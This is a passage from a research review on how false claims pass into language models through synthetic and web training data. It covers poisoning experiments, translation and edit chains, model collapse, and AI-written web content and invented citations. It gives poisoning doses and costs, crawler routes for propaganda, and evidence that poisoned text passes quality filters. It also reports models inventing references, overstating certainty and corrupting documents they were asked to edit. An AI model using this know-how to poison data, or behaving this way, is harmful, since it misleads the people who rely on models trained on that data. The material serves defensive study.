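The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Training on thousands of documents had given it a new answer without removing its knowledge of physics. A request for criticism presumably makes the model use more of that knowledge, and an inverse cube law conflicts with far more of it than the date of a golfer's decision does.

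The student's probabilities before training were a good predictor of which false claims it would learn. Slocum and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the true and false answers in multiple-choice questions. This comparison accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

Churina and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with common, concrete facts shifting more than specialised ones. Their false answers were often close substitutes for the true ones, such as a hockey ball for a puck, and could be accepted without contradicting basic physics. How much other knowledge depends on a fact may matter more than how familiar the fact is, but neither study tested the two separately.

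### One token in 100,000

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation was enough to make a model more likely to spread medical errors. This is the smallest percentage among the experiments in this section. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write articles that contradicted accepted medical practice, substituted these for some of the text in The Pile, a popular training dataset, and trained models from scratch. Human reviewers then read hundreds of passages that the models wrote from prompts such as a condition's name followed by "treatment", and marked the harmful ones.

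That percentage is more text for the larger models. The models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 31.4 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 314,000 tokens. Those with 4 billion parameters were trained on 104.7 billion, so it is about 1.05 million.

Secondary reports give two harm rates for this dose. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as finding that harmful content increased by 4.8% after they replaced a million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles about vaccines. The articles cost $5 to generate. The total matches the larger model's token count. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information, but does not identify the model.

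The 4.8% and 7% figures can both be right, because the first is an increase over a clean model and the second is a total. The increase must be in percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8% that ended at 7% would be a difference of only about 0.3 points. That is far too small to detect in a few hundred passages, yet Alber and colleagues found a statistically significant effect. If both figures describe the same model, the clean version produced harmful content a little over 2% of the time, but they may equally well describe models of different sizes.

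The larger doses were 0.5% and 1% of all the training tokens, or 157 and 314 million tokens for the smaller model. They were 500 and 1,000 times as large as the smallest dose. TechSpot also misreports these percentages as shares of the relevant information on a medical topic.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Their estimate keeps the planted articles at the same percentage of the training data. If the absolute number of examples matters more, as it did for trigger phrases, the original 2,000 articles might be enough.

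The damage did not show up on ordinary tests, as the altered models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. A benchmark covers many subjects, so it will contain few questions about any one planted claim. Models this small also tend to score poorly on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

Three attempts to repair the models did not significantly reduce harmful content. The researchers told a model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The first two attempts were unlikely to work because the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied text.

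Alber and colleagues had more success screening what the models wrote. GPT-4 broke each passage into statements with three parts, such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease. A program then looked for a match for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 such statements drawn from medical literature, and flagged any statement without one. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

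The screen would probably perform worse in ordinary use than these figures suggest. Together with its overall accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If only 7% of a model's passages were harmful, only about one in nine flagged passages would be harmful. The screen could still select passages for a person to check, but deleting everything it flagged would also remove more than half of the harmless passages.

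### The doses side by side

| Experiment | Amount of false text | Share of the training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues, 10% false | Up to 24,000 tokens per fact | 10% | False answer 5–9% of the time |
| Churina and colleagues, all false | Up to 240,000 tokens per fact | 100% | False answer 55–64% of the time |
| Slocum and colleagues | 1–5 million tokens per claim | About half of the documents | Plausible claims took hold |
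| Alber and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 1.05 million tokens about vaccines | 0.001% | Harmful content rose by 4.8 points |

The token counts for Churina and colleagues assume that training used every available token position and divided the text evenly between the facts. Even with these generous assumptions, their models needed less false text per fact than Slocum and colleagues' did. Counting tokens exaggerates the difference, because a 500-token document contains a lot of background and may state the claim only a few times.

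The medical result looks far more alarming when the false text is given as a percentage of the training data than when it is counted in tokens. A million tokens is at the bottom of the range in which Slocum and colleagues succeeded in implanting claims, and the medical effect was also small. Timing complicates the comparison, because Alber and colleagues spread the false text through pretraining, so their models were also trained on true medical text before and after it. The other two groups added it to a finished model, with no later training to correct it.

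The experiments also measured different things. A vaccine article could contain many false claims, and reviewers counted any harmful passage, even if it repeated none of them. A model can become less reliable about vaccines in general without learning a particular false claim.

### Repeating a falsehood without believing it

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, separated what a model asserts from what it believes. They chose 12 facts on which Qwen3.6-27B strongly favoured the truth, and had it write two sets of false answers about each. For the first set, they instructed the model to assert the false version and never admit it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the false version was true and had consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the student saw only questions and answers.

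Both kinds of training made the student state the falsehood when it answered new questions. To find out which version it still represented as true, the researchers used a truth probe and calculated

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated statements.

A positive result means that the true version still ranks higher inside the model. After training on the coherent false world, most results were negative, meaning the false version ranked higher. Training on answers written under only an instruction to assert a falsehood changed the belief less, although the student still repeated the claim.

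The more a student still believed the true version while stating the false one, the more often it gave misaligned (harmful or otherwise unwanted) answers to unrelated questions. On one set of questions, the correlation was 0.96 after excluding one outlying fact. Training on the coherent world produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The correlation can't establish that the inconsistency caused the misalignment, because there were so few facts and the two sets of answers also differed in wording.

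In a related experiment with mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong solutions to over 60% after training on nonsensical ones. The student models wrote solutions about as wrong as those they were trained on but still favoured the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. A teacher model's unintended errors should mostly be slight, and they come mixed with correct answers, whereas every solution in these training sets was wrong.

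Conversely, a probability test can point to a false belief that has little influence on a model's decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8–100% of the time.

The models then played a guessing game in which a fixed program had to find a country's capital among eight cards by asking seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities. With the false training, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with matched true training. The effect was small partly because the program can correct one wrong answer. But even on single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest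 model favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models with true training. Repeating one kind of sentence changed how the model completed that sentence much more than it changed other uses of the fact.

Training on false statements could also weaken a model's preference for the true answer without reversing it. After training on 500 false statements, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smallest model, the true capital's lead over the false one in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. These apparently unharmed facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program switched from the true capital to the false one. Further training on true statements restored the direct answers but not the decisions in the games.

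General benchmarks revealed the false content no better than they had in the medical experiment. In a separate run on capitals, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on false statements lost 4.4 points on a broad test of knowledge, but a model trained on true statements lost almost as much. The 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed more than 180 arrests for arson, but police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on a hundred passages, about 4,500 tokens in total, the models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. They often repeated the claim about arrests without the number. When the researchers changed the count to 24 but kept the misleading wording,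 the models still reported arrests. Checking only whether a student model repeats its teacher's wrong figure could therefore miss a false claim that the student did learn.

### From planted errors to accidental ones

Suppose a teacher writes a million documents and mentions the town of Varnholt in three of them, giving 1874 twice and 1862 once. These experiments give no reason to think that the two mentions of 1874 would overturn a date the student already knew well. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents, and they removed contradictions that an accidental error would leave in place. The planted falsehoods also had supporting detail, whereas a teacher that gets one date wrong may describe the rest of the town's history correctly. Krestnikov concludes that models fail to filter consistent or learnable falsehoods, not falsehood in general, which is another reason to expect less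 harm from scattered mistakes.

The comparison is less reassuring when the student has never learned the true date, because the false text then has no earlier belief to override. This was the case for Slocum and colleagues' claims about events after the student's knowledge cutoff. Some of those claims seemed plausible to the model even before training. None of these studies measured how many mentions it takes to teach an obscure false fact to a student that has learned nothing about the subject, although this is probably the most common situation in distillation.

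Accidental errors also tend to be plausible. If a teacher wrongly gives 1874 for Varnholt, a student trained on similar text will probably assign that year a relatively high probability too. Since the student's initial probabilities predicted well which planted claims it would learn, an ordinary teacher error may need less repetition than a claim about gravity or cake temperatures.

A teacher's systematic errors most closely resemble planted ones. If a teacher generates 10 million documents and repeats the same misconception in only 0.05% of them, the student trains on 5,000 documents that contain it, which is within the range that Slocum and colleagues found effective. Most of those documents would mention the claim only in passing, so the effect could be weaker. But the misconception would appear in varied contexts, which help a belief spread to related reasoning.

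## Passing facts through a chain of models

The experiments so far follow an error from one teacher to one student. Researchers have also studied text that passes through models many times, using two designs that are easy to confuse. In a text chain, a model with fixed parameters repeatedly translates, rewrites or edits a passage, each time starting from its previous output. In a training chain, researchers train each new model on text written by the previous one. If Varnholt's founding date changes from 1847 to 1874 in a text chain, the false date exists only in the passage, whereas a later model in a training chain may give 1874 even without the passage in its prompt.

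### A lorry driver's fine

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English passages into another language and back 100 times. They took 150 passages of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections, covering news, film scripts and book summaries. The main models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). The table tracks a news story that Llama translated into Thai and back.

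| Round | The story | Changes since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver gets a fine after his load of slabs falls off on a bend and wrecks a passing car worth £50,000 | |
| 2 | A stone slab falls off and damages a car worth up to £50,000 | Substitution: several slabs become one, and the wrecked car is only damaged |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine after a large rock falls off it on a bend | Omission: the driver. Substitution: the lorry becomes a bus, and the car's value becomes the fine. Invention: passing cars swerve off the road |
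| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it | Omission: the passing cars. Substitution: the fine becomes compensation. Invention: a lane change and an explosion |
| 100 | A small car gets $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock | Omission: the lane change. Substitution: the bus becomes a car |

The number 50,000 remained through all 100 rounds, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A check for the number alone would have missed this. The explosion entered the story between rounds 10 and 50 and was still there at round 100. Because each round starts from the previous output, the model treats an invented detail like an original fact. It can't recover a lost detail unless it learned that detail in training.

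An omission is the least harmful change for a student trained on such text, because it only removes a fact, while a substitution or invention gives the student something false to learn.

### How much each round loses

To measure the drift, Mohamed and colleagues used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to break each translation into atomic claims, short statements that can be checked one at a time, and to check each claim against the original passage. A translation's factual precision is the share of its claims that the original supports. Omissions mostly don't lower this score, so a translation that kept one true sentence and dropped the rest could still score well.

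The table shows the average change in this score per round for the news stories, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language in between | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These averages can't apply to all 100 rounds, because a score that starts at 1 would fall to zero by the end at −0.01 per round. They presumably give more weight to the early rounds, so they are more useful for ranking languages than for predicting how much of a passage will survive. Mohamed and colleagues note that languages in the Latin script did best, but Vietnamese, which also uses that script, did worse than the European languages. Their other suggestion, that models do worse in languages they saw less of in training, fits the figures better.

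Chains with several languages lost almost all their factual precision within ten rounds. When Llama and Mistral took turns at random and each round passed through both French and Thai, precision was 6.3% after ten rounds and 4% after 100. With Chinese and German added, it was 5.4% after ten rounds and still 4% after 100. Losing a constant quarter or so of the supported claims each round would explain the drop by round ten, but would have left practically nothing by round 100. The remaining few per cent are presumably very general claims, such as that an accident involved a car.

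In a smaller test on 30 news stories, the researchers asked the models to rephrase the text in English instead of translating it. Factual precision fell more steadily and had not levelled off by round 100.

Lower temperatures and stricter prompts reduced the loss. When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, factual precision fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. It fell fastest at a temperature of 1. One story reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish associations after crowds booed their national anthems. After 100 rounds near zero, the story still included the booing. At 0.75, it described the anthems themselves as offensive, and at 1 it mentioned only unspecified "incidents". A prompt that forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail preserved more facts than a bare request to translate.

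### Claims that become more certain

A rewrite can keep a claim but state it more firmly. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49%, the edit makes a correct statement false.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a sentence when they rewrite it. Five models paraphrased or simplified single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrote them as news, and GPT-5.4 mini judged which version sounded more certain. The judge's ratings matched the average human opinion better than a typical annotator's did. Depending on the model and task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites changed the certainty, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report gave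 a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences, 20% were more certain than the original after one pass and 40% after five. If each pass had made a fifth of the remaining sentences more certain, the total after five would have been 67%. In the scientific sentences, most of the change happened on the first pass. This may be because a model can remove a hedge only once.

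Always choosing the most probable next word made this problem worse, although a temperature near zero preserved more facts in the translation chains. Both results can hold because a model's most probable wording can keep the main facts but omit a qualifier such as "may". A developer who lowers the temperature to protect facts could therefore pass more unjustified confidence on to the student model.

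### Long chains of edits

The translation studies used small models, but stronger models also damage text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models, including leading ones from early 2026, on pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them again in date order. The documents came from 52 fields, and a program for each field scored how much of the original content remained.

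The table compares the measured scores with the scores that would result if every round trip preserved the same share of the content as the first.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10, with steady compounding | After 10, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 31% | 49.5% |
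| GPT-4o | 45.6% | under 0.1% | 14.7% |

The loss slowed but did not stop. After 50 round trips, GPT-5.4's score was 58.7%. If the loss had compounded at a steady rate, the score would have been about 5%. The later round trips repeated earlier edits, so content that had survived an edit once was probably more likely to survive it again.

The averages also hide large differences between documents. At least 80% of each model's loss came from single round trips in which a document lost ten points or more. GPT-5.4 had such a failure in 14% of its runs on the first round trip and in 55% by the tenth, so almost half of its runs had none by then. The generation recursion assumes that every fact is equally likely to be lost. If some facts are much more likely to be lost than others, they disappear first and the average loss slows, even though the remaining facts are no safer than before.

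Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the leading models mainly corrupted content that stayed in the document. The leading models did less damage overall, but a larger share of it was in a form that a student model could learn as fact.

### Where text chains settle

A chain can also settle on a version that the model tends to produce. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains from 20 human-written texts. They asked models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, but not whether its facts were preserved.

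For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a straight line:

final value = a + s × initial value.

If each new chain starts where the last one ended, the value approaches a/(1 − s), provided that s is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor and define its strength as 1 − |s|. For example, if a is 600 characters and s is 0.4, the attractor is 1,000 characters and its strength is 0.6. A text of 2,000 characters shrinks to 1,400 after one chain and 1,160 after two, and eventually approaches 1,000.

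An attractor appeared in every case, but this is a modest finding because the definition requires only that a chain's starting value partly loses its influence. The differences in strength are more informative. Attractors were strongest in chains that continued a text and weakest in chains that rephrased it. With Llama 3, a higher temperature strengthened the attractors in the rephrasing task, which otherwise gives the model little freedom.

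Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, looked at exact wording. When a model always chose its most probable next word, the chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". A chain that enters a cycle keeps any false claim that all the sentences in the cycle share. With random sampling, two thirds or more of GPT-4o mini's chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 of 500 rounds. The facts in these chains may have settled even while the wording kept changing.

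### Fluent answers with the wrong facts

Research on training chains started with a broader problem than factual errors. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained indiscriminately on other models' output lose rare content. Later studies measured facts directly.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 over more than ten generations on short passages from Wikipedia. In different chains, the previous model's text made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the training set. After each generation, the researchers asked 500 exam questions on five subjects, such as world religions and US history. They describe three stages:

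- At first, the model keeps most of its factual accuracy.
- Next, its answers remain fluent and confident but are more often wrong.
- Finally, its text breaks down into repetition and gibberish, and its accuracy approaches chance.

The chain with only synthetic text reached the second stage early and went on to the third. The 50% chain reached the second stage around its middle, and the 25% chain reached it late.

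One question was what two groups in ancient India had jointly opposed. In the 50% chain, the fourth generation gave the right answer, "Brahminic orthodoxy", with 88% probability. The sixth gave the wrong answer "Legalistic asceticism" with 90% probability, and the eleventh repeated it with 98%. The all-synthetic chain gave the same wrong answer in the second generation and produced gibberish by the eleventh. In the 25% chain, the eleventh generation returned to a different wrong answer, which the original model had given before any of this training.

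These examples are weaker evidence than they look. For another question, Keisha and colleagues report that the starting model gave different answers in different chains, although every chain should have started from the same model. They did not test a mixture of only human text, so repeated fine-tuning may account for part of the decline. The training text was general passages that probably contained nothing relevant to most of the exam questions, so the model may have lost the right answers without learning wrong ones from a teacher.

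Testing the model on facts from its training text would help with the last problem. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a test that gives the model the start of a passage and compares the probabilities it assigns to a true and a false continuation. In one item, the two continuations describe an album as the metal band Slayer's second collaboration with a producer or as its first. Like other pairwise tests, this one reveals little about what the model would answer instead.

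Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, included the missing comparison with human text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 medical questions, each with a passage from a research abstract. In one chain, every model after the first learned from its predecessor's answers, while in the other, every model learned from the original human answers. The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter models changed from the first to the fourth.

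| Measure | Trained on predecessor's answers | Trained on human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the diseases named in the human answer (0 to 1) | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Share of named diseases and chemicals found in the passage | −24 points | +9 points |
| Length of answer | +18 words | −5 words |

Repeated fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the decline. The answers grew longer and named more diseases and chemicals that were not in the passage, even though every model was given the passage. Bhandari and Lingthep point out that such a name isn't necessarily a medical error. The program also required exact matches, so it would have rejected a correct synonym.

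### Keeping true text in the mix

Le (2026) came closer to following individual facts through training in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*. He invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities, and wrote sentences about where they lived. Each generation of OPT-125m, a small language model, was trained on a mixture of these true sentences and text produced by the previous generation. In "restart" chains, every generation started from the same pretrained model, which had no information about these people. In "inherit" chains, each generation started from the previous generation's parameters.

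In some chains the facts stayed the same. In others, people moved to another city between generations, so sentences copied from older models could become false. The table gives average accuracy over generations 6 to 10, with the share of outdated answers in brackets.

| True text in each generation | Facts fixed, restart | Facts fixed, inherit | 40% move each time, restart | 40% move each time, inherit |
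|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% | 4% (10%) | 9% (20%) |
| 30% | 19% | 65% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) |
| 50% | 32% | 81% | 23% (7%) | 46% (19%) |

Models trained entirely on true text scored 53–55% and gave outdated answers at most 3% of the time. In the restart chains, an outdated answer could come only from the previous model's text or from a chance guess. The extra outdated answers are therefore good evidence that the students inherited outdated claims from their teachers' text.

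Le describes the restart chains with a recursion for the share of facts that a generation knows:

next share = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × current share.

φ is the chance that the true text supplies a fact, σ is the chance that the copied text passes it on, and u is the chance that the fact has changed. With φ at 15%, σ at 50% and u at zero, the share settles at about 26%. If φ is zero and copying is imperfect, the share falls towards zero. Le estimated φ and σ from the chains with fixed facts, then used them to predict accuracy in the other chains. For people mentioned a few times per generation, the average error was 2.3 percentage points. The formula did not work for the inherit chains, where models also kept knowledge in their parameters.

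Accuracy on facts about the 200 most frequently mentioned people hardly declined in the restart chains when nobody moved. Their cities appeared hundreds of times in each generation's text, so copying errors were unlikely to displace them. A date like Varnholt's, which might appear once or twice, would be much easier to lose.

Inheriting parameters helped the models accumulate facts in this experiment but harmed them in another. Le trained chains on abstracts of recent research papers, with 30% human text, and the inherit models became worse at predicting rare words than the restart models. The inherit models were still declining after ten generations.

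How much true text seems to be enough also depends on what is measured. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), 10% real text per round kept a small model's output diverse while its predictions of human text continued to improve. In Le's restart chains, with the same percentage, students got only 11% of the facts right. The two experiments differ in other ways, but good average predictions of text don't guarantee that arbitrary facts survive. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the evidence on collapse as fragmented, partly because researchers measure collapse in different ways.

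### From a drifted text to a false belief

A text chain can't prove that a student trained on its output would treat the drifted version as true. The model that turned the lorry into a bus was translating, and a model can translate a false sentence without treating it as true. The story would also be one document among millions in the student's training data. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models came to treat plausible false claims as true only after training on thousands of documents that all supported the same version.

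Whether drifted stories could add up to that many depends on how often separate chains make the same mistake. If a hundred websites each ran the lorry story through their own series of translations and the lorry became a bus on eighty of them, a student model would probably learn that it was a bus. Mistakes that differed from site to site would do less harm. Perez and colleagues found that chains drift towards the tone and length a model tends to produce, which makes shared mistakes plausible, but none of these studies counted how often independent chains produced the same false claim.

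Researchers could test this by training student models on the output of many separate chains, with and without the original articles, and then asking the students what fell on the road and who received the fine.

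## Generated falsehoods on the web and in later models

Outside the laboratory, a later model can learn a generated falsehood by accident, such as the date of 1874 in the regional guide that mentions Varnholt. For that, the following has to happen:

1. Somebody publishes the guide.
2. Other writers or models copy the date.
3. A crawler collects some of the pages.
4. A developer's filters keep them in a training set.
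5. The later model learns the date from them.

There is evidence for each step, but none of the best-documented cases traces a single claim from the model that generated it to the training of a later model. Some of the best-known falsehoods came from people or older software, not from a language model.

### How much of the web models write

About 10% of English-language web pages collected in July 2026 showed significant signs that a model had written or edited them, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a report from the US-based Pew Research Center (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

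Pew Research Center took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and scored them with Open Pangram, a detector whose scale runs from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). It flagged any page that scored 0.2 or more. About 1% of pages from before ChatGPT were also flagged, when there was very little AI text to find. If that error rate still holds, nearly one in ten of the pages flagged in 2026 is a false alarm. On a test set of 62,370 pages, Open Pangram agreed with the same company's commercial detector 96% of the time. Because both detectors label most pages human, they would often agree by chance. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.61.

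The figure for recent pages is less certain than the overall one. Only 10–15% of pages have a publication date in their code, so the figure is based on fewer than about 1,500 pages in the July snapshot. Dated pages also may not be typical of the web.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive and detector but got much higher figures. They estimate that AI had generated or edited text on 24% of pages across all languages in August 2026, and on 33% of pages written only in English. Their sample had 5.1 million pages from 2019 onwards. They added a second detector for English and used labelled examples and pages from before 2022 to correct for false alarms and missed AI text.

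The table compares Pew's uncorrected figures for English pages with these corrected estimates for all languages.

| Type of website | Flagged, early 2021 | Flagged, 2026 | Corrected estimate, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Part of the gap exists because the two groups counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of the archive. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, including them would lower the figure for English-only pages to roughly 19%, still nearly twice Pew's. The correction for missed AI text may explain some of the remaining gap.

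The corrected estimates still contain errors. For 2019, before chatbots were in public use, they range from 0.8% to 4.9% AI text, depending on how well connected a website was. The 21.7-percentage-point increase since December 2021 is therefore more trustworthy than the 24% total. The increase has also sped up, from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since.

About four fifths of that increase came from the least connected websites, such as small businesses' and local organisations' sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest group and 11.6% in the highest, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard. A developer who favours prominent sources would take in less AI text. But a fact like Varnholt's founding date is most likely to appear on the website of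 a local hotel or history society, where AI text is most common.

### Generated text is not necessarily false

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate that by mid-2025, models had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published websites. This figure includes human writing that a model only edited, and a generated page can be entirely accurate. To test whether the web became less accurate as AI text spread, the team used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five checkable claims per page from monthly samples, and 50 people searched for evidence for or against them.

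Months with more AI text did not have more false claims. The correlation was −0.19, which could easily be due to chance. But each person checked claims from five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month, too few to detect a modest change. The checkers also counted a claim as false only if they found evidence against it. They would probably have found no evidence either way about an invented date for an obscure town.

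Invented references in scientific papers are easier to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared 111 million references from 2.5 million papers with large bibliographic databases. Some references failed to match even before chatbots, usually because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase above that earlier level. They estimate that four collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

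By August 2025, the increase had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. At about 51 references per paper, this is roughly one invented reference for every seven papers. In SSRN, a repository of working papers in the social sciences and law, the increase was 1.91%. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones.

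The evidence that language models invented the unmatched references is indirect but fairly strong. Their numbers began to rise after ChatGPT's release, and fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more of them. In earlier experiments, models asked for references invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of them, depending on the model and the task. Authors evidently remove many invented references before publication, or rely on models for only some of their references.

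Moderators and reviewers catch few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references in papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators. When they traced papers from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, to their published versions, 85% of the invented references remained. Even specialists in language models miss them. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025.

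### A paper that does not exist

An invented reference that appears in only one paper is unlikely to have much effect on a later model, since it took thousands of documents to implant a claim in the planting experiments. But some invented references recur. The researcher Ben Williamson describes one in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). A journal he edits received a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", a paper he had supposedly written. He then found the same title online with a different journal and a different list of authors, which named Nelli Piattoeva as his co-author. Williamson and Piattoeva have written together, but they did not write that paper.

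Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the nonexistent paper had 43 citations in Google Scholar. A language model probably made the original error, but Tay points out that references to nonexistent papers are older than language models.

Some of the 43 authors may have got the reference from chatbots rather than from one another. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this phantom paper. The study concluded that models predictably combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords, so two people who asked chatbots for sources on data in education could have received the same title independently. The changes in authorship and journal suggest that this happened at least sometimes, since someone copying a reference would normally keep those details. Either way, the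 papers would repeat a false claim in a later model's training data.

Repetition also makes the error harder to detect. According to Information Matters, academic search engines collect the references inside papers as well as the papers themselves, so a search for a nonexistent article can return an entry that seems to confirm it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries in Google Scholar. Their method accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing the same title, so it would tend to miss the most widely copied invented references.

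Zhao and colleagues, like *GhostCite* (2026), warn that future models could learn these references from the papers that contain them, but neither study tested whether any model has. This would be difficult to test because a model can generate a reference to the phantom paper without having been trained on one, as earlier models presumably did.

### From the crawl to the training set

Propaganda websites provide some of the best evidence on which pages crawlers collect. People came up with many of the claims on these sites, but the pages reach a training set the same way a model's accidental errors do. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI tools to publish millions of articles. DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, which X users write to correct posts (*Russia-linked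 Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). Readers and crawlers can therefore encounter the network's claims through more trusted sites.

In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The site publishes a full list of its pages for crawlers to follow. A Chinese network called Glassbridge was less successful at getting its articles into the archive because its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. The archived copies DFRLab checked contained no article text.

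Developers then filter what the crawler has collected. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced nonsense text from Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated pages. The researchers searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training collection built from Common Crawl. The two crawls that supplied those documents contained 36 of the maze pages, one of which had reached FineWeb. In one passage, a match between the Red Sox and the Dutch "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter had classified the page as English with a confidence of 0.985.

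The rate of one page in 36 matches the result from the researchers' own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which kept 3% of the archived maze pages. The filters therefore removed nearly all of the nonsense. They would probably remove a far smaller share of well-written falsehoods, because they select for writing quality, not accuracy. When the researchers ran text from published poisoning attacks through such filters, it passed at nearly the same rate as the clean versions.

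Ordinary AI text also gets through filtering. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb limited to educational pages, and Nemotron-CC, another filtered collection. In both, the estimated probability that a document was AI-generated stayed flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply.

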